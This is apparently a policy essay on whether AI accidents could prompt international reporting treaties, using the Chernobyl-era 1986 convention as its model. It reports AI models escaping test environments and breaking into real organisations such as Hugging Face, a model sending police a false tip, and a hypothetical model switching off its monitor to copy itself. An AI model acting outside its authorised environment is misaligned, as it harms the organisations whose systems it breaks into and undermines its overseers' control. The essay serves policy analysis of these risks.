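Some older treaties would cover certain AI accidents because they apply regardless of the cause. If an AI system helped someone make a virus and an outbreak followed, the International Health Regulations would require the government to notify the WHO. If an AI system caused a reactor accident, the Notification Convention would apply. These treaties leave a gap for accidents that spread through computers, such as an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) breaking into foreign networks.

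California's emergency office may pass reports of AI accidents to the federal government but does not have to. Only the federal government could make a treaty on reporting such accidents, and if it did, it might have to warn other countries about an accident that had been reported only to the state.

The voluntary channels are better suited to studying accidents than to raising an alarm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common format for incident reports in 2025. It also runs a public monitor that collects incidents from news articles, so the monitor cannot warn a government about an incident journalists have not yet discovered. A typical entry, OECD's *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah* (2026), concerns report-writing software that picked up the sound of a Disney film. An AI system wrote the summary, and the entry carries a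 disclaimer that it should not be treated as the official view of the OECD or its members.

Government AI safety institutes formed an international network in 2024, with ten members including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU. They run joint tests and compare methods. China is not a member, and the network has no accident-reporting duty comparable to the one in the 1986 treaty.

### When should an accident be reported abroad?

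In April 2026, a small research group examined which AI incidents ought to be escalated internationally. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, reviewed rules from AI, public health, finance and other fields, and reduced 27 possible considerations to eight tests:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is it outside the rules' scope, as military uses often are?
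3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once, even if nobody has been harmed.
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents, so that they should be judged together?
5. What kind of harm did it do, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require other countries?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
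8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

An incident falls into one of three categories: "escalate", for international coordination; "alert", for sharing information or offering support; and "discard". The researchers worked through ten documented incidents, asking which test would have caught each one and on what evidence. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result changed.

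Five incidents were rated "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". The tests worked best for sudden, severe events clearly linked to AI, such as an espionage campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude against critical infrastructure in several countries. In one case that was discarded, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, allegedly did not alert the authorities to violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The case failed the first test because AI had not caused the attack, although it is a clear example of information not reaching the people who needed it.

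Gomez and colleagues found four reasons why the existing rules may miss serious incidents.

The rules require reporting only after harm occurs. A company may see its model help somebody with a weapon but never learn what that person did next, and the people who see the harm may not know that AI was involved. The company therefore has the early evidence but also the least incentive to report it. The researchers see this as an argument for compulsory reporting.

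**The rules apply to incidents one at a time.** At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of real people who had not consented. Each image might rate as a moderate harm, but the combined harm was severe. EU rules require banks to add up computer failures with the same cause, whereas California's law refers to "a single incident".

**Some thresholds are hard to apply or too narrow.** A company cannot easily decide within days whether it has breached EU law on fundamental rights. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are clear, but they leave out many serious cases, such as a data breach that causes psychological harm among 10,000 users.

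Some harms have no clear start, so a government can't report them as an accident on a particular date. For example, OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring the rate and reporting an abnormal rise, as banks do with fraud losses. This would also help with a weakness in OpenAI's estimate, which doesn't show how many of these people were unwell before they used the chatbot.

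The four reasons are more convincing than the scores. The same team designed the tests, chose the incidents and judged the results, and it acknowledges that other assessors might decide differently. Two of the five "escalate" results also look doubtful. The researchers count the Grok images and the psychological harm as passing the severity test once individual cases are grouped, but they also report that neither reached the required level 4 in any category of harm. They evidently thought both cases were serious enough to escalate anyway.

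The study also treats California's clause on deceptive models as the only current reporting requirement that applies without confirmed harm. The EU's voluntary code is a partial exception, since it sets a five-day deadline for reporting stolen model weights.

Compulsory reporting by developers would still miss some cases. Gomez and Machado's project summary, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, gives the example of state-run propaganda campaigns that left no sign in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists found them.

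### Eighty-one days in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). One was the police department's page for information on open cases, where the model filled in the form as if it might have relevant information.

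The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reported the department's complaint that nobody had informed it for months. The police had not noticed the tip themselves because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. In a statement, they reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

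The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. In others, Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw or reached data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026), Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, and the Trump administration warned AI companies to secure their systems.

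None of the laws in the table probably required this report. Nobody died or was injured, and a false tip to a police website does not fit California's clause on deceiving the developer. New York's law was not yet in force. Anthropic seems to have disclosed the incidents by choice, so it could also choose when to disclose them.

A legal deadline might not have helped much anyway, because California's 15 days start only when the developer discovers an incident. Discovery can come late, as it did with some more serious incidents the same year. In July Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations' real systems during security tests, in which they were supposed to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, the models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords,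 and two of the organisations had not noticed.

Anthropic had found these three cases by searching about 141,000 records of its models' work. The search missed a fourth case, from January. Staff came across it in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

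Anthropic did not discover a break-in for about seven months, even though it had a complete record of it. Officials in Moscow knew about the damage to the Chernobyl reactor within about a day. Anthropic's problem was mainly finding the incident among hundreds of millions of records. A stricter duty to report would not solve that unless companies also had to search their records for incidents.

Congress has had to ask for this kind of information. In August the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to Anthropic to ask how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised environment, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to any government body. In a later letter, the office complained that Anthropic had not answered whether anyone had noticed suspicious network traffic before 23 July.

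### The 1986 treaty rewritten for AI

Adapted to an AI failure that spreads abroad, the three central articles of the Notification Convention might read:

> **Article 1.** This convention applies to any accident in which an AI system acts, or is likely to act, outside its operator's control, and the effects have reached or may reach another state and could be significant for public safety there. It covers systems that a party, or a person or company under its jurisdiction or control, develops or operates. **Article 2.** The party shall immediately notify the states that are or may be affected, directly or through an international agency, of the accident, its nature, when it began and which systems are involved. It shall promptly provide the information in Article 5. **Article 5.** The information shall include, as far as the party has it: the model, its developer and its operator; the assumed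 or established cause and the likely course of events; the number of copies running and the tools, accounts and passwords they can use; the networks through which they could spread; traces that can help others recognise the copies; protective measures taken or planned; and how the system is likely to behave over time.

The grammar of the treaty survives well, but several of its terms depended on physics.

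| 1986 term | AI equivalent | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| A facility under a state's control | The developer, the operator or the data centre | Often three different countries; for weights that anyone can download, perhaps nobody has control |
| Release of radioactive material | Actions outside the operator's control | No common unit; one can count copies or computers entered |
| Crossing a border | Reaching computers or people abroad | Yes, but ordinary AI services do this constantly |
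| Radiological safety significance | Serious danger to the public abroad | No equivalent of a radiation dose |
| Time and exact location | Start of the failure and the machines involved | Usually, if logs exist; there may be many locations |
| Quantity and composition of the release | Number of copies, abilities and access | Partly |
| Weather conditions | Network connections and shared software | Partly, but without anything like a weather forecast |
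| Measurements from the environment | Logs and traces on affected computers | Yes, if their owners keep and search them |
| Protective measures | Shutting the system down, changing passwords, repairing software | Yes |

The hardest term to replace is "radiological safety significance". Governments disagreed in 1986 about how much radiation made milk unsafe, but they could all measure it in becquerels. They would have no common measure of the danger from an AI agent loose on foreign networks. They could count the computers it had entered, but one computer at a hospital may matter more than a thousand in an office.

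The border test would also exclude far fewer accidents in AI than in nuclear power. A radioactive cloud rarely crosses a border, but a chatbot run from California answers people in Brazil all day. Almost any failure of a popular model would have effects abroad, so the duty to report would depend nearly entirely on how the treaty defined significance.

The test that Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed in 1986, based on domestic emergency measures, would transfer better to AI. The trigger could be an emergency shutdown of a model or an order to disconnect it. According to the follow-up letter from Casar's office, OpenAI had quarantined an internal research model after its own incident and was holding back its largest planned training run. Outsiders can establish that such steps took place without agreeing on how dangerous the model was. But a company might delay a shutdown to avoid reporting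 it, just as a government might delay an evacuation.

Article 5 would also be awkward to apply, because a description of how an AI system broke into a network could help somebody else do the same. Radiation readings helped neighbouring countries without revealing much sensitive information. Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Governments would probably send much of the useful information in confidence, as the 1986 treaty allows.

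The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl plant, so the officials who had to warn other countries could demand information from its managers. Most leading AI models, by contrast, belong to private companies, and a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. The rewritten treaty would therefore also need to be backed by national laws that make companies look for dangerous failures and report them before anyone is hurt. Apart from California's narrow clause on deceptive models, the laws in the first table mostly do not require this.

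## Could an AI accident force a secretive state to be open?

An AI accident could probably force a secretive government to admit that something had gone wrong, but only if the accident did visible damage abroad and outsiders could trace its source. Many AI accidents would not meet both conditions. A government that admitted an accident could still hide the cause, and Chernobyl gives little reason to expect it to accept permanent inspectors afterward. Democracies are secretive too. Almost nine months after American missiles hit an Iranian school, the Pentagon had not published its findings on what went wrong or what part AI played.

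### The steps from accident to openness

Five steps led from the explosion at Chernobyl to the treaties of 1986:

1. Evidence crossed the border. The wind carried fallout to Sweden whatever Moscow decided to say. A failing AI system reaches other countries only if it has a network connection or customers there.
2. Outsiders traced the evidence. The mixture of radioactive substances pointed to a reactor, and the weather pointed to the western Soviet Union. AI systems leave logs, which record what a system did to a computer but not necessarily who built it or set it going.
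3. Denial became costly. Foreign governments had their own measurements, and the European Community stopped buying food from the Soviet bloc. A government can deny an AI accident more cheaply while the evidence is ambiguous, because it can blame criminals or a rival state.
4. Leaders saw a gain in disclosure. Gorbachev wanted arms agreements, and his country had a nuclear industry to defend. Leaders with a secret AI programme may think they have more to lose, since an honest account of a failure could show rivals how capable the system is.
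5. An institution had draft rules ready. Experts at the IAEA turned existing guidelines into treaties in four weeks. AI has plenty of draft rules, but no agency with the IAEA's membership and experience.

How far an AI accident would get along this path depends on what kind of accident it is.

| | Failure inside a closed laboratory | Deployed model harms people abroad | AI-driven break-in that spreads | Military AI error |
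|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence abroad | Usually none | Users' saved conversations | Logs on the victims' computers | Damage and weapon fragments |
| Can outsiders trace it? | Only through leaks or spies | Yes, though they may struggle to prove that it caused the harm | Often not without the developer's help | Often to the attacker, rarely to the AI |
| Cost of denial | Low | Lost customers | High if outsiders trace it | Depends on allies and voters |
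| Gain from disclosure | Little | Keeping a foreign market | Showing that it was not an attack | Little |
| Rules ready | None between governments | National laws | Cybersecurity contacts, but no treaty on AI accidents | Laws of war, but no duty to reveal AI's role |

### A failure inside a closed laboratory

Suppose a model in a state laboratory switches off the software that monitors it and starts copying itself to other machines, and the staff shut it down before it spreads outside the building. Satellites can find a large data centre, and a drop in its electricity use might show that work had stopped, but routine maintenance would look the same. Other governments would have to rely on spies or on staff who talked to learn of the accident.

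A government that found out about another country's AI accident might not tell anyone. The CIA kept what it had heard about Kyshtym secret for almost 20 years. An intelligence agency today might stay silent to protect its source or to avoid frightening people about AI laboratories at home.

Private laboratories in open countries can also keep such failures secret. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. The signs appeared weeks before the models broke into another company's systems in July 2026. OpenAI described them publicly only in late August, in its report on that break-in, and might never have done so without an outside victim.

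### A deployed model that harms people abroad

Suppose an update makes a popular chatbot give dangerous medical advice, and people in several countries follow it. They have saved their conversations, and foreign officials can ask the model the same questions. Everyone knows who made the chatbot, but it is harder to show that its advice caused a particular death, because some of these people were already ill. Scientists have a similar problem with cancers after Chernobyl. They can estimate how many the fallout caused but can seldom say which ones.

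If the developer has published the model's weights, foreigners can study the faulty model without anyone's permission, which was not possible with the Chernobyl reactor. But they would still lack the training data and the developer's internal test results, and someone might have altered the copy that did the harm.

Governments can also threaten to shut a product out of their market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI then published more about how it used personal data, and the service returned within about a month. In January 2025 the same authority questioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy, and the authority ordered a block.

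Those disputes were about privacy, not accidents, but they suggest that the threat of a ban works best on a company that wants to stay in the market. The regulator also gets only as much information as it needs to lift the ban. A developer could fix a dangerous chatbot without explaining what had gone wrong, and its government might never have to disclose anything.

### An AI-driven break-in that spreads

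The closest AI parallel to the alarm at Forsmark came in July 2026. Over the weekend of 11 July, an intruder got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to download. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole intrusion. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was responsible. It reported the intrusion to the police.

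On 21 July, OpenAI identified the intruders as its own models. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the models had been taking a test of hacking skill, escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* that Hugging Face learned this roughly ten days after the intrusion.

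In 1986 Swedish experts traced the fallout to the Soviet Union within about six hours of the Forsmark alarm, without Moscow's help. Hugging Face had a much more detailed record, but OpenAI identified the models responsible. Hugging Face might still be looking for a criminal if the models had belonged to a government that preferred to say nothing.

Investigators could improve their chances by arranging access to AI models without restrictive safety filters before an emergency. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because the log contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. OpenAI has since given the company access to its models without the restrictive filters. Police can also demand records from the online services that an intruder used, though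 this works less well when the trail ends in a country that refuses to cooperate.

Once OpenAI had admitted responsibility, its silence about the details became embarrassing. Within days, executives at other AI companies demanded more information (Fortune, 2026), while OpenAI's president avoided journalists' questions. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report on the break-in. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts the two companies' disclosures. OpenAI published its full report about five weeks after its admission.

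The disclosure may have encouraged Anthropic to announce its own models' break-ins on 30 July. The powerful Mythos 5 was among the models involved (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). The American government said less. The White House was monitoring the OpenAI incident (Revell, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*, 2026), and the FBI declined to comment (Combs, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, 2026).

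In one respect, a break-in by an escaped AI agent might push a secretive government towards openness more strongly than fallout did, because it looks like a deliberate attack. Hugging Face treated the break-in it suffered as one, whereas nobody in Sweden thought that the Soviet Union was attacking with radiation. A government whose model had broken into a foreign power grid might admit the accident to avoid retaliation. It would probably have to hand over logs before anyone believed it, since a real attacker could also claim that a break-in was an accident.

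A government that launched a deliberate attack has no such reason to confess. In May 2017 the WannaCry program locked files on more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day and demanded ransoms. It disrupted British hospitals and cost an estimated $8 billion worldwide. Governments later attributed it to a group linked to North Korea. North Korea denied involvement and did not become more open. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with improving Britain's own emergency arrangements, but write that it led to very little international regulation because no institution had authority over the problem.

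### A military error: the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

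Foreigners had good evidence of who fired the missiles, since neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks, but they could not tell from a crater how the target had been chosen. The American military was using Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, and people began drawing lessons about AI before they could know what Maven had done. In March a Ukrainian drone developer was already calling the strike an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

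The best account so far is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which drew on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. It listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI among the causes of the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises these findings, but its headline overstates them by naming only AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

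David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

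Most of these statements are compatible, since a system can suggest a target from an outdated record and an officer in a hurry can approve it. The disagreement is about how much blame each deserves, and the commanders and the software's makers each look better if the fault lies with the other side. Only the military's records could show what Maven displayed and how long anyone spent checking it.

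The Pentagon has been slow to release them. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reported that American officials knew within hours that their military was responsible. Press TV is Iran's state broadcaster and has an obvious interest in this claim, but it attributes the claim to officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. President Trump publicly blamed Iran long before that investigation finished.

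Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike. But the military delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings of the investigation on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

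The comparison with Chernobyl is uncomfortable for Washington. Within four months of the explosion, Soviet experts had given foreigners hundreds of pages on the accident, whereas the US review has not been released. Americans had advantages that Soviet citizens lacked, because reporters could publish much of the review and legislators could complain openly. But leaks are a poor basis for judging a targeting system, since readers cannot see what the officials left out.

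### The argument that a disaster would help

Some people who want stricter control of AI expect that only a disaster will bring it about. They use the term "warning shot" for an event that reveals a larger danger without being the worst case. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says the head of a leading AI company told him that governments would not step in until there was a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". In *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels quotes Russell as saying that this executive considers such a disaster the best case, because the alternative is a bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later.

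Russell attributes the executive's pessimism to competition. He says in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) that the heads of the main AI companies want to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and their investors would remove them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has also warned that an AI "Chernobyl" is coming, according to *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026).

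Russell does not name the executive, so nobody can check the remark. The executive also expected a disaster to make governments restrain AI companies, which is more than Chernobyl led to, since the 1986 treaties left every country free to run its reactors as it liked.

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States and China will not accept binding limits on AI at present, but that a crisis could briefly make agreement possible, because inaction would become more damaging and the people who usually block agreement would lose influence. They do not say that a crisis is desirable. The outcome would depend on the preparations that governments and companies had already made.

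The ozone treaty of 1987 supports this argument. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut the chemicals responsible. They could move that quickly because the United Nations' environment programme had already spent years on the problem and industry was developing substitutes.

For AI, Chatham House recommends, among other things:

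- draft treaties in separate parts, so that governments can adopt whichever parts fit the crisis;
- emergency contacts between governments, like the Moscow–Washington hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis;
- channels through which companies can quickly tell governments about failures;
- joint investigations, so that several countries can say together what caused a crisis;
- teams of technical experts ready to help across borders;
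- outside monitoring of how AI systems behave, using the parts that the public can reach;
- ways to pause or shut down a dangerous system.

Of these, joint investigation and outside monitoring would probably do the most to open up a secretive state, because they do not require its consent. An emergency contact would help a government that wanted to explain an accident before its rivals mistook it for an attack. The expert teams would do less. Chatham House suggests basing them on the international network of AI safety institutes, starting with allied countries, but China is not a member of that network. It could refuse to admit such a team, just as Moscow could refuse foreign help in 1986.

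Important governments also need to have helped write the draft treaty. Chatham House gives the example of a 2016 agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases used in refrigerators. An American-led draft had been ready for years, but governments had also discussed it informally. Similarly, Soviet experts had worked on the IAEA's guidelines on nuclear accidents two years before Chernobyl. Chinese officials would not have the same early involvement in a text written only in Washington or London.

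Governments could use smaller incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, to practise. They could test whether investigators in different countries can exchange logs and agree on what happened, and then add rules one at a time. Drafting rules before an accident saves time, but somebody still has to check that they fit the actual incident. Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the break-in, although their draft was dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed it. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. But its reporting duty excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the break-in.

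### Why an accident could make secrecy worse

Chernobyl was embarrassing because it showed that Soviet technology was worse than foreigners had thought. An AI accident may show that a country's technology is better than foreigners had thought. A model that escapes from its laboratory and breaks into foreign networks is badly controlled, but it is also a powerful hacking tool. The government responsible might classify the work more strictly and spend more on it, while rival governments might conclude that they were falling behind and race to catch up instead of negotiating.

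Governments can also respond to a dangerous capability without telling other countries much about it. In June 2026 American export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 18 days, Tom's Hardware reported. Such controls keep a technology away from foreigners and may make an accident less likely, but they do not help other countries learn from one.

Blaming foreign sabotage would be easier than it was in 1986. Soviet leaders could complain about Western propaganda, but they could not plausibly claim that another country's reactor had contaminated Sweden. After a break-in, the accused government can suggest that hackers stole the model or that a rival planted false traces in the logs. Both are possible, so even neutral experts might not dismiss a denial. An innocent government might also struggle to prove its innocence without revealing secrets.

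Companies would also own much of the evidence. Wilkinson and colleagues write that regulators mostly cannot force developers to hand over all their training data, model designs and safety test results, and lack the computing power to test the most advanced models independently. So a government might be unable to give an honest account even if it wanted to, and could cite commercial confidentiality if it preferred to stay silent.

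But private ownership can also help openness. OpenAI could not control what Hugging Face published, and competitors had reason to ask awkward questions. A state that owned the laboratory, the hosting company and the newspapers would face neither problem. An accident is more likely to become public where the state controls less, provided it harms somebody outside the company. The Pentagon's conduct over Minab suggests that this advantage is smaller when the work is military.

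On balance, an accident might well force a secretive state to admit that something had happened, as the optimists argue, but the pessimists are probably right that it would not force the state to explain it. If hospitals abroad had been damaged and several countries had checked the logs, the government would find it hard to deny everything. It could still say only that a test had gone wrong and that it had shut the system down, a statement much like the first TASS notice about Chernobyl. Whether it said more would depend on whether its leaders thought they had something to gain.

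### Admitting an accident and accepting inspectors

Admitting an accident means giving up one secret, at a time the government can partly choose, while accepting continuing inspection lets foreigners look for undisclosed secrets year after year. The Soviet Union did both within two years of Chernobyl, but the foreigners inspected troops and missile bases, and Moscow let them in mainly to get arms agreements it wanted for other reasons.

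Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have already set out a detailed plan for inspecting AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans. Countries would ban new training runs that used more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, and would approve and monitor smaller runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. The ban would be strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

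The inspectors would mostly watch computer chips. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Under the plan, anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips to check whether people were training new models or only running existing ones. Devices built into the chips might later make some visits unnecessary.

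This goes much further than the 1986 treaties, which gave the IAEA no right to enter a power station. It would also be harder to accept than the inspections under the 1987 missile treaty. An inspector could count missiles without learning how to build one, but somebody with access to the computers running an advanced model might copy the model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to a model's weights or training, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, and the United States currently prefers to shield its AI companies from regulation.

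Monitoring chips instead of inspecting model weights might address part of the Chinese objection. But the plan would also restrict research into better training methods, which a small team can do with few chips, so inspectors could never be sure they had found everything.

Scher and colleagues write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. An accident might help create it by frightening both countries' leaders, as Chernobyl seems to have sharpened Gorbachev's fear of nuclear war. The leaders would still have to want a limit on AI more than they wanted to win, and to believe that the other side would comply only if somebody checked.
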